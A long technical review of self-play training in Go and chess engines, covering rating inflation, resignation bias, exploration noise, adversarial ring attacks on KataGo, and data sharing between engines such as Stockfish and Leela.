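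If errors that decide games had been accumulating, the ratings would have peaked and then declined. That didn't happen over 117 days, so *r* must be well below 1 for most errors that affect results between these networks. The ratings are much weaker evidence about errors that don't make a network lose games to related networks.

### Why ratings within one family can mislead

A rating based on each network's results against its immediate predecessor can rise without any real progress. For example, there could be three styles of play, A, B and C, where B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in 75 percent of games. A 75 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo. A training run that moved from A to B to C and back to A would therefore show a gain of 573 Elo, even though the engine would be playing exactly as it did at the start.

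Tian and colleagues call such self-play ratings inflated for this reason. They also found that comparing networks at shorter intervals gave a larger total rating gain for the same training run. As an alternative, they used Nash averaging, which rates each network by its results against a mixture of all the networks, chosen so that no network can expect to beat it. This measure showed a loss of strength between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the ordinary self-play rating did not show.

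A small chess study, *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka 2026), gives a more direct example. Alsakka tried to improve a network by evolution, randomly changing its parameters, letting the altered copies play, and keeping the best. When each copy had to beat the current champion, the champions gradually got weaker, because a copy could beat its parent without being better overall. Testing every copy against one fixed network stopped the decline.

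The results were still noisy. The best copy seemed to lead the original by 47 Elo and passed a 120-game confirmation match, but in a cleaner match of 400 games it was 24 to 41 Elo weaker than the original. Choosing the best of 16 copies from small samples had favored copies that had been lucky.

KataGo's developers used a wide variety of pairings in their test games, but they still warn that their ratings may not carry over to other programs, or even to other KataGo networks when the gap is large. Games against other programs are a better check. In May 2020 KataGo topped the 9×9 rankings on a public server for Go programs, where its opponents included programs trained specially for that board size. Against the strongest of them it won close to half its games, lost one and drew the rest. Wu also reported that a network from an earlier KataGo run won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo at equal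 search. So a good part of the improvement was real. Games against other programs can still fail to reveal an error that all Go programs share, and they can't reveal one that nobody knows how to exploit.

### Real results, and resignations

The engines' developers built several protections against accumulating errors into the training loop. The most important is probably training on the game result. Cyanogenoid argued on the Leela Chess Zero blog that this keeps search values from being based only on earlier search values.

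Game results can keep errors from building up only if the games are played to the end. Engines resign games they seem to be losing to save computing time, and the recorded result then depends on the network's estimate of who would have won. This caused a problem early in ELF OpenGo's training. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. The stored games then contained more White wins and less variety, which could have reinforced the original mistake. The network's measured error in predicting results fell at this stage, so by that measure it appeared to be improving.

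Tian and colleagues dealt with this by drawing equal numbers of White and Black wins for training. The prediction error rose again and then stayed level. AlphaGo Zero used a different check. It forbade resignation in 10 percent of self-play games to measure how often a player that would have resigned went on to win, and it adjusted its resignation threshold to keep that figure below 5 percent. Ten percent of the three-day run is roughly 490,000 games, all played to the end regardless of the network's evaluation.

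### Exploration noise

If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it and training will never raise its probability. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random numbers into the policy at the start of each search:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

The noise *η* is a set of random probabilities, drawn afresh each time, that puts most of its weight on a few moves. A move with a network probability of 0.001 that receives 0.2 from the noise starts with a prior of about 0.05, roughly fifty times its network probability. The search can still reject the move after exploring it.

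Noise has a cost, because most of the moves it promotes are bad and their extra visits end up in the training target. It can also fail to help, since even a good move may look poor on its first evaluation and get no second look. Wu addressed both problems in KataGo. The search has to give each move it has tried a minimum number of visits:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

where *N* is the total number of visits so far. At a prior of 0.05 and 600 visits, that is about eight. Before training, the program subtracts the forced visits again, unless the search would have chosen to make them anyway.

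In a test of about two days' training, leaving out this refinement lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,276, and KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu saw little effect early in training and more later, and suspected that the benefit would keep growing. Both versions had some kind of noise, so the comparison tests a better way of using it.

Alsakka found that a weak chess network trained from scratch couldn't force checkmate, so its self-play games kept ending in draws and the value estimate had nothing to learn from. Adding noise at the root of the search tree, which is meant to prevent this problem, fixed it.

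### A window of recent games

A network trained only on its latest games may overfit to their quirks and forget how to handle situations that no longer appear in them. A network trained on every past game would spend much of its training imitating weaker predecessors. AlphaGo Zero sampled its training positions evenly from the most recent 500,000 games, or 20 batches of self-play games. ELF OpenGo also used its most recent 500,000 games, which typically came from more than 25 different networks. KataGo used a window of recent positions that grew from 250,000 to about 22 million during its 19-day run in 2019.

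The evidence for the training-data window is suggestive and mostly informal. In one of Wu's comparison runs, every move got a full 600-simulation search, so the program finished fewer games. The network overfitted badly until Wu doubled the window. Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when the program played far fewer than ten new games per training step, which they also attributed to overfitting.

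The most dramatic case is Alsakka's study, which began self-play with a chess network that had learned from Stockfish's evaluations and was rated about 2,150. Intensive training on small sets of new games lowered its rating to 1,407. Adding a store of older games and lowering the learning rate stopped the collapse, but the two changes were made together, so either might have been mainly responsible.

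### Testing each network before it plays

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to meet a 55 percent win threshold in a 400-game match. Since Go has no draws, a network of equal strength would pass by luck about one time in 50, and one 35 Elo weaker would practically never pass. The test also often rejects small improvements, since a network 20 Elo stronger would pass only about 18 percent of the time.

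KataGo's test is more lenient and requires 100 wins in 200 games. An equal network passes slightly more than half the time, and one that is 35 Elo weaker passes about 9 percent of the time. The test is enough to stop a sudden collapse but would not reliably stop a slow decline, because a network only 10 Elo weaker passes more than a third of the time. Neither test can detect a mistake that both networks share.

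AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo did not use any such test. Tian and colleagues compared the two procedures by training a small network for 12 hours with each, and the version without tests won 100 games to 0. This isn't a fair trial of the tests, because the AlphaGo Zero procedure made the machines wait for one another and throw away unfinished games whenever the network changed. Removing these delays made self-play more than five times faster on the team's hardware. The experiment shows that a loop can make rapid progress without testing its networks, but not whether tests would have reduced ELF OpenGo's later swings in strength.

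### Separating the copying from the search

Search makes the training targets steadier. Once an engine has played a game, the search probabilities and the result are fixed, and the network learns from them much as it would from labelled photographs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program that learns without any search. Its network training and policy improvement are intertwined, which, according to the paper, makes it harder to train than AlphaGo. To stabilise training, QZero takes its targets from a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's.

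KataGo also uses averaging, although it has a search. It saves the network's parameters about every 250,000 training samples and builds each new candidate from a weighted average of recent snapshots. This smooths out some of the random error in *d*, but it can't remove a mistake that all the snapshots share.

The large runs used these protections together, in different combinations and on different hardware, so we can't trace the contrast between AlphaGo Zero's smooth curve and ELF OpenGo's uneven one to a single difference. The tests that remove one protection at a time are all short or small.

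### The 2026 dispute over whether the loop was needed only once

Running the self-play loop only once would take less compute and leave less room for things to go wrong. In February 2026, two writers on chess engines disagreed about whether one run is enough. A blog post discussed on the technology forum Hacker News as *Chess engines do weird stuff* argued that it is. By the post's rough figures, a good network is about 200 Elo better than a bad one, while search adds about 1,200. A bad network with search is therefore far stronger than a good network without it, and can be used to train the good one. Once anyone has produced a large collection of searched games, later networks can learn from it. According to the post, Lc0's BT4 network, which had learned from existing games in this way, got worse when its developers put it into the self-play loop.

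The developer of the chess engine Viridithas replied on 12 February that a network distilled from old searches can't go beyond the knowledge in those searches. To get past that limit, developers have to run the self-play loop, in which they search with the new network to produce better data than the old teacher could, and then distill again.

The blogger's answer in the discussion narrowed the disagreement considerably. The blogger argued that one self-play run gets close to the best play anyone has achieved, and that because the best engines now improve slowly, developers can keep learning from that run's games for years, perhaps a decade.

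Both sides are partly right, because a network can reach different levels with and without search. An old engine's searched games limit how well a new network can learn to judge positions without search. The student has a lot of room to improve below that limit, since an older Lc0 network in DeepMind's tournament, described above, was 566 Elo stronger with a 400-simulation search than without one. Every improvement in the student also makes a better engine when the student does its own search. That is how Monroe and colleagues' large Chessformer could learn from a smaller network's games and end up stronger than the engine that played them.

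A student network can learn only so much from old games. If it learned to reproduce the searches behind them perfectly, it could learn nothing more from those games. But its own searches would now start from the old search's conclusions. In an ideal case, where a network exactly reproduces a search ten moves deep, looking five moves ahead with it is as good as looking fifteen moves ahead with the old network. Only new games would contain those deeper results. If Mcgowan is right in thinking that BT5 had already learned what it could from the available games, Lc0 has come close to this limit with at least one network.

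The claim about BT4 is harder to judge, since the post gives a single outcome and no measurements. That outcome could have occurred without errors accumulating. A self-play run has to produce games quickly, so it uses short searches, and it deliberately adds noise. A network that had already learned from a very large and carefully chosen collection of games might be stronger than such a run could sustain. It would then decline to the level the run could sustain, as in the model above, and stop there.

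### A small loop that fell short of its teacher

Alsakka's study, posted on the TalkChess forum in July 2026, shows something like this. Alsakka trained a small network of 3.45 million parameters on about 395 million positions that Stockfish had evaluated. He then stopped using Stockfish and had the network play itself with MCTS, training it on the visit counts and game results as AlphaZero did. After the fixes for forgetting and for too many draws, the network's raw policy levelled off at about 1,950 to 2,030 Elo, below the 2,150 it had reached by learning from Stockfish. Evolution did no better in the 400-game match.

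The ratings are imprecise because they come from small numbers of fast games against Stockfish at limited strength. Alsakka allows for an error of about 100 points in either direction, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, though comparisons between ratings on the same scale are more reliable than the ratings themselves. One person did the work on two desktop computers, and nobody else has repeated it. Alsakka estimates that AlphaZero used about a thousand times as many games.

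Alsakka attributes the plateau to limited scale and suggests that the search was too weak to produce targets better than the network itself. But in the same study, 800 simulations raised the supervised network's rating by 286 Elo, so unless self-play used a much shorter search, its targets should have been clearly better than the raw policy. A shortage of games seems a more likely cause. Strength rose with the number of games, and training on few games makes the copying error *d* large in every round, so the loop levels off at a lower strength.

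A training loop can improve a network even on modest hardware. Wu mentions that several people have used KataGo's code to train a network from random play to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU. But a network that starts from random play can hardly get worse, whereas Alsakka's had already learned from a far stronger engine, and it played too few games of its own to replace that engine as its teacher.

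## Weaknesses that self-play does not reveal

KataGo's measured strength rose throughout the first 117 days of its long training run, but its networks kept misjudging some positions that an amateur reads correctly. Such errors can persist through years of training because self-play corrects a network only on positions its own games reach.

### How a misjudgement escapes correction

Suppose a network wrongly rates a group of White's stones as safe. White leaves the group undefended, and Black, who relies on the same network, doesn't attack it. The group survives, White wins, and training on that result reinforces the wrong rating. White did win under the rules, so nothing in the game record looks wrong. Self-play never includes a better opponent who would have captured the group.

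Search corrects a misjudgement only if it reaches the end of the game or a position that the network judges correctly. If capturing a group takes 20 moves and each move has three plausible alternatives, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The search also spends little effort on an attack that the network rates as pointless. Until the search gets far enough, it only averages evaluations that share the same error.

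Ratings from games between related networks don't reveal a blind spot either, so it is usually found only when someone outside the self-play loop supplies a position that exposes it.

### The flying dagger

Go players have worked out standard sequences for the corners of the board, similar to chess openings. One of the most complicated is the flying dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. KataGo misread it, and in the last 40 days of its 157-day training run, its developers tried to fix this with positions from outside self-play.

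KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes training in which outside material, including human games, supplied 5 to 10 percent of the positions. Some served as starting positions for self-play games. Others came with a hint, a good move that the network might not expect, and the search had to examine that move more deeply than it otherwise would. KataGo still played out every game itself, so the outside material changed which positions it learned from, but the rules of Go still determined who won.

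The main network's rating barely moved. In KataGo's training history it was 1,687 on day 117, 1,698 on day 129, 1,680 on day 136.5 and 1,690 on day 145.5. In the three weeks before the change it had gained about 3.5 points a day, a pace that would have added another 100 points by day 145. It later rose to 1,919, but the developers attribute that to reductions in the learning rate.

The experiment may have worked even though the rating stayed flat. The developers suspected the networks had to "spend effort" on shapes that seldom come up when KataGo plays itself, which would hardly improve their results against other KataGo networks. They hoped for better results against other opponents but had not yet tested this. The run may also have been levelling off at that learning rate. Either way, a developer who watched only the rating would have had no reason to keep the new data.

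Training on outside positions doesn't always weaken a network. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained for several months on 9x9 games from many different starting positions. This network is much stronger at 9x9 than KataGo's main networks, but the varied positions may explain only part of the gain, because it also specialised in that board size.

### A week on one problem

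In 2019 KataGo's developers tested whether an engine could master a single position that it did not understand. They chose problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. In its solution, huge groups race to capture each other, one misplaced stone can decide the game, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. People have studied the problem for years and published books about it without settling the answer.

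Engines of the time almost completely failed to analyze the problem correctly. In a blog post, Jane Street, a trading firm that supported the project, attributes this to the engines' known weaknesses in large-scale fights and unusual shapes. General knowledge from ordinary games helped little in a position that required such precision.

The developers started from KataGo's strongest network, which was about as good as ELF OpenGo, and trained it for one more week on 28 GPUs. They changed several things:

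- About 70 percent of self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that kept the network's general skills intact.
- Only one in six of the problem games began at the initial position. The others began partway through lines from human analysis or lines that KataGo itself had preferred in the first days. KataGo received these positions without any indication of the best move.
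- Because the problem asks for the best score and not just a win, they adjusted the second player's bonus points in each game to whatever KataGo currently considered fair. Winning then required getting the score exactly right.
- They halved the window of recent training data so that games from the problem would influence the network sooner.

KataGo kept switching between known human solutions during the week. It rediscovered the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, only in the last few days. By the end it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and it seemed to have found a few mistakes in their side variations. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. Black wins by three points in the best human solution, but White wins by one or two in KataGo's. Early human study supported the new moves but was not conclusive.

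Even so, KataGo remained badly overconfident or underconfident in a few lines, and in some it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move. The experiment shows that the ordinary self-play loop can learn an extremely difficult position once its games reach it. Nobody tested how well KataGo would have done from the initial position alone, so how much it depended on the human lines is unclear. The week's training addressed only one problem, not large fights in general.

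### Programs trained to beat KataGo

People already knew where to look for the weaknesses in the flying dagger and the old problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo. The program, called an adversary, repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's policy to predict the replies. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

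The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

A Go game ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 percent of these games after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computing budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

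Another adversary, trained against this patched version with about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo often rates its winning chances above 99 percent until one move before the capture.

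The unpatched KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human. With ten million simulations per move, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. A search that long takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. Its wins are therefore evidence of blind spots in KataGo, which they would not be if it simply played better Go.

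People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

### How far the weakness extends

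The same adversary did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Leela Zero used up to 40,000 simulations per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000.

Even a 3.5 percent win rate is remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs, and these figures probably understate how much of the weakness the engines share. The adversary's search predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's policy, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo repeatedly played moves it had not predicted. A human attacker can adapt, and the expert beat Leela Zero with the same strategy when the engine searched 100,000 positions per move. Others have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and the Chinese engine FineArt.

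A likely explanation lies in how networks evaluate whether a group is safe. In Go, a group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A network may count eyes, or the empty points next to a group, by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This works on an ordinary group, but around a ring the count can return to its starting point and include the same eye again. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that double-counted eyes would lead a network to rate the group as certain to survive, because groups with two or more eyes almost always do in ordinary games.

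Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault of this kind. They compared KataGo's internal activity on a position containing a ring and on a nearly identical position with the ring broken. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels. This shows where the network treats rings differently, but not what those channels compute.

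### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. Within five months the original adversary had stopped winning. In one test, KataGo won all 50 games with only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

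Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own, which by then was used in a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. The researchers attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had both trained on ring positions for more than twice as long as the earlier network.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo.

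The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. If KataGo misjudged rings of stones because convolutional networks pass information only between neighbouring points, a transformer might avoid the mistake. Trained from scratch on its own games, the transformer reached roughly top-human level with 32,768 simulations per move.

The table gives the results of attacks trained specifically against each network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the lower of the two figures for the December 2023 network.

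| Network | Attack | Attacker's win rate (KataGo's simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, with ring positions in training | Ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| December 2023, with ring positions in training | Gift | 91% (512) |
| May 2024, with more such positions | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 42% (65,536) |
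| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Atari ring, from a newly trained attacker | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% (65,536) |

Every defence failed against a new attack, though the first two made attacks harder. The nine-round defence did well against the attackers it had trained on. With at least 16 simulations per move, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but it rarely scored 100 percent even though those adversaries were weak players. The different rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to handle. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular versions instead of the general rule.

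The atari ring is named for the many stones it leaves one move from capture. The project's page on *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the attacker leads KataGo to build pairs of stones two points apart, which is normally an efficient and well-connected shape. The pairs later join into a large ring. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer stressed that this attack and the one on the transformer exploit the same basic weakness as the original attack.

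In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that looked captured survives. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture had been legal. The mistake takes only two or three moves, which is strange for such a strong engine.

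The transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the sole cause. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer without further training. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to make the network explore. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. A transformer could also learn a counting method that fails on rings.

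KataGo has added transformers since those tests, starting with the experimental training support listed in its May 2026 release notes. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers Are Here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention rings. The latest published attack results appear to be for the May 2024 network. The new transformers may well resist the known attacks, but the results for the earlier transformer give no reason to expect that the architecture alone will protect them from new ones.

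### Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so even after attacks have exposed some of a program's weaknesses, testing cannot prove that none remain. A full check is possible in smaller games where a solver can find the best move in any position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on two such games.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first player to get four in a row wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

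The study compared ordinary self-play training with a version that also trained the policy on the solver's best moves. For each method, the researchers collected 60 games from the starting position across three training runs and tested the programs on a few dozen random positions.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
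| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

With self-play alone, the first mistake in Chomp always came on the opening move, and in Connect Four it typically came on the first or second move. Opening positions come up more often in self-play than any others, so rarity can't explain these errors. The Connect Four figures may somewhat overstate the errors, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and might count a slower winning move as a mistake.

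On square Chomp boards, the self-play program matched the solver on every winning turn in the games the researchers examined. A simple winning strategy on these boards is to take the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copy the opponent's moves on the other side. This strategy fails when the board is one column wider because the board is no longer symmetric.

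Kong and colleagues also measured how often the side in a losing position won anyway. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of the 814 positions that were lost with perfect play, or 14 percent, because the opponent made a mistake. In Chomp the figure was 3 to 4 percent. Training on such a result would push the value estimate in the wrong direction. This is the same problem as the ring that survives because nobody attacks it, but here a solver can count the cases. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean weaker play, since the stronger Connect Four program had more of these cases than the weaker one.

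Training on the solver's moves helped greatly in Chomp and modestly in Connect Four. This suggests the networks could represent much better play than they had learned through self-play. But the study used small programs and few runs, and it didn't test whether more search or longer training would have closed the gap.

The 10×11 Chomp program played perfectly from the starting position but chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering into positions it knows, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position that can arise. Self-play trains a program to be a champion, but an adversary trying to win looks for positions that the program misplays.

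### Nim and the difficulty of parity

Nim is a simple game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses when every column has an even number of ones and wins otherwise.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first column contains one 1 and the last contains five, both odd numbers, so the player to move is winning. Taking the whole heap of nine makes the number of 1s in every column even.

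The rule depends on parity, or whether a number is odd or even. For a string of zeros and ones, the parity is

$$\mathrm{parity}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n) \bmod 2$$

and changing any one digit reverses the answer. Suppose every remaining heap has a single counter. The player to move then wins if the number of heaps is odd. Anyone who can see all but one place on the table, where there may or may not be another heap, has no idea who is winning. In chess, by contrast, somebody who sees half the board and notices an extra queen can already make a decent guess.

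Networks usually first learn features that partly predict the answer, then refine them. Parity has no such features, so training has nothing to refine until the network gets the entire calculation nearly right.

Self-play makes this harder because the results are unreliable at first. In a simplified model, let the player who is winning make a mistake with probability *q* at each decision, which hands the win to the opponent. After *m* such decisions, the chance that the player who was originally winning still wins the game is

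$$\frac{1+(1-2q)^m}{2}$$

With *q* = 0.02 and eight decisions, the result is right 86 percent of the time. With *q* = 0.2 it is right only 50.8 percent of the time, so it carries almost no information about the original position. A network that plays badly can therefore hardly improve by learning from its own games.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. With five heaps, the policy found the best move far more often than random choice would. With seven, it did little better than chance, and the value estimate identified the winner about half the time. The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off.

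The study also reports that the value estimate was right in 90 percent of five-heap positions, but a program that called every position a win would score the same. Whatever the first four heaps contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes for the fifth makes the position a loss. The policy's results are better evidence of what the network learned.

In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap, and the search had not found it after more than four million simulations. The policy gave 97.4 percent to taking eight, which the value estimate correctly rated as terrible. The published percentages imply that the winning move got one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in four million. If the first visit had returned a good value, the search would have revisited the move at once. The value estimate must therefore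 have been wrong about the winning move, and the policy gave that move so little probability that the search rarely revisited it.

Search did correct the program's mistake in a six-heap position where the policy favored the wrong move less strongly. The winning move had 54 percent of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99 percent after four million. Four million simulations made no difference from the start of seven-heap Nim, where both outputs were almost uninformative. Taking seven counters from the heap of 11 is a winning move there, but it got 1.15 percent of the visits, when an even split among the 49 legal moves would have given it about 2 percent.

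Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. They first replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position and so don't have to generalise. The tables picked the best move about twice as often as the network had. This suggests that the loop can work on a small board, and that the network's difficulty in learning the pattern limits the loop. A lookup table can't scale to chess or Go because it learns nothing about positions it hasn't visited.

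In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Parity doesn't matter in this game, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, which saves as many moves as possible for later. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds. This result is consistent with parity being the obstacle, but the new game is so much easier in every respect that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The main network also processed the heaps in order. Since order is irrelevant in Nim, a network that ignored it might have done better.

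One proposed remedy is to give the network several recent positions at once, since comparing them might reveal the pattern. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp, where it did not improve play and often made it worse. They note that a move in Nim changes one heap, whereas a move in Chomp can change much of the board, so their result doesn't rule out the remedy for Nim.

### More search or new data

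Search helps much more against some attacks than others. By a rough Elo estimate, KataGo gained about 270 points against the atari ring each time its search doubled, at least as much as the 150 to 250 that its developers expect in ordinary play. Against the ring attack on the December 2023 network, it gained about 70 points per doubling. Against the original ring attack, before any defence, it gained only about 40 per doubling between 4,096 and ten million simulations. That last estimate rests partly on 50 games, and the true gain could plausibly be 30 to 50 points. Even so, an undefended KataGo would need an impractical amount of search to become safe from that attack.

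The gift attack also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, which is consistent with the mistake playing out over only a few moves. Zhou and Riis give a similar example from chess, using a position built to imitate a small Nim game. Lc0's policy ranked a losing pawn move above the right one, but its value estimate was higher for the right one, and the search switched to it after three evaluations.

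Sometimes a different kind of search would help more than a longer one. In a game against Stockfish, Lc0 missed a forced checkmate in five moves and could not find it even after more than a million evaluations. The policy gave the winning first move a fairly high probability, 16.5 percent, so the search must have gone wrong later in the line. Alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost immediately because it doesn't rely on a network to select which replies to examine, but it can't do the same for a capture in Go that takes dozens of moves on a crowded board.

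Training on new data helped when people could supply the right positions. KataGo learned to handle the old Japanese problem after a week of training on games that started from it, and adding a small share of ring positions to its training data stopped the original attack. The developers hoped the new networks would handle the flying dagger better, but there is no other evidence that they did. In each case, someone had to notice the mistake first. Training on known ring positions also did not protect KataGo from new variations of the ring.

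General resistance to ring attacks therefore remains unproven, as does the ability to learn parity on larger boards. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go engine fully robust, since learning to resist any one of them takes little computing. Finding the attacks is harder. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They suggest developing faster ways to generate attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, some of which might discover ring attacks on their own.

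## Engines trained on one another's data

Another engine's data can include positions that an engine's own games never reach and better evaluations of familiar positions, but it can also include the other engine's mistakes. Developers share data anyway because it takes far longer to produce than to use. An Lc0 self-play run can take half a year, whereas in 2021 Stockfish's developers had software that could train a good network on existing data in a couple of hours.

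### Positions, evaluations and whole networks

Some developers borrow only positions. The chess engine Seer takes its positions from human games without copying anyone's evaluations of them. Seer's author, McMonigle (2021), explains in *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?* that its labels start from endgame tablebases and work backwards, so that exact results for positions with few pieces help to label positions further from the end of the game. An engine trained on borrowed positions can inherit gaps in the collection, since it never sees the kinds of position that are missing, but it can't inherit misjudgements from the source because the labels are its own.

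Some developers train their network to reproduce another engine's evaluation of each position. Stockfish is trained this way on Leela's evaluations. If Leela overrates a kind of position, the error becomes part of Stockfish's training target.

An engine can also use another project's network outright. In the forum discussion *Leela data worth +20 elo* (2022), Frank Quisinsky counted seven engines on his rating list that ran with a Stockfish network file. Those engines share the network's misjudgements and can correct them only by searching differently.

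### Stockfish's training data since 2020

According to McMonigle, the labels for Stockfish's first network combined the engine's hand-written evaluation with the results of self-play games, and later networks were trained on the evaluations of earlier ones. A few days after the first network's release, Vieri (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200810-0529*, introduced the first network trained on search scores. For about ten months, Stockfish therefore improved through its own training loop, which used alpha-beta search instead of MCTS.

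That changed on 14 June 2021, when the developers adopted a network trained on Leela's self-play data. The table shows how the data grew afterward.

| Date | Version | Who evaluated the positions | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | First network | Stockfish | Millions |
| June 2021 | Development version | Leela (T60 and T74 runs) | Not published |
| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | Leela and Stockfish | Billions from each |
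| December 2022 | Development version | Leela (T80 run) added to earlier data | About 9.5 billion added |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 | Leela | Over 100 billion |

The December 2022 addition covered only two months of Leela's games. Before using these games, Xu corrected them with endgame tablebases, which were complete for six pieces and partial for seven (Xu, 2022, *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*). In positions the tablebases covered, Stockfish therefore learned from proven results instead of Leela's evaluations.

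Training has also become more elaborate. In *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726*, Xu (2023) trained a network from scratch in six stages, using different collections of data. Stockfish's developers have since automated such training sequences so that anyone can reproduce them.

### Borrowing among Go engines

Go developers began by sharing a whole network. On 2 May 2018, Facebook (2018) released ELF OpenGo's code and trained network, which had beaten a week-old version of Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. Somebody soon converted the network to Leela Zero's format, according to the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. The Leela Zero project scheduled a match between the two networks on its volunteers' computers but cancelled it because the conversion was faulty. Once a conversion worked, the volunteers also generated training games with ELF's network, but nobody appears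 to have measured how much those games helped.

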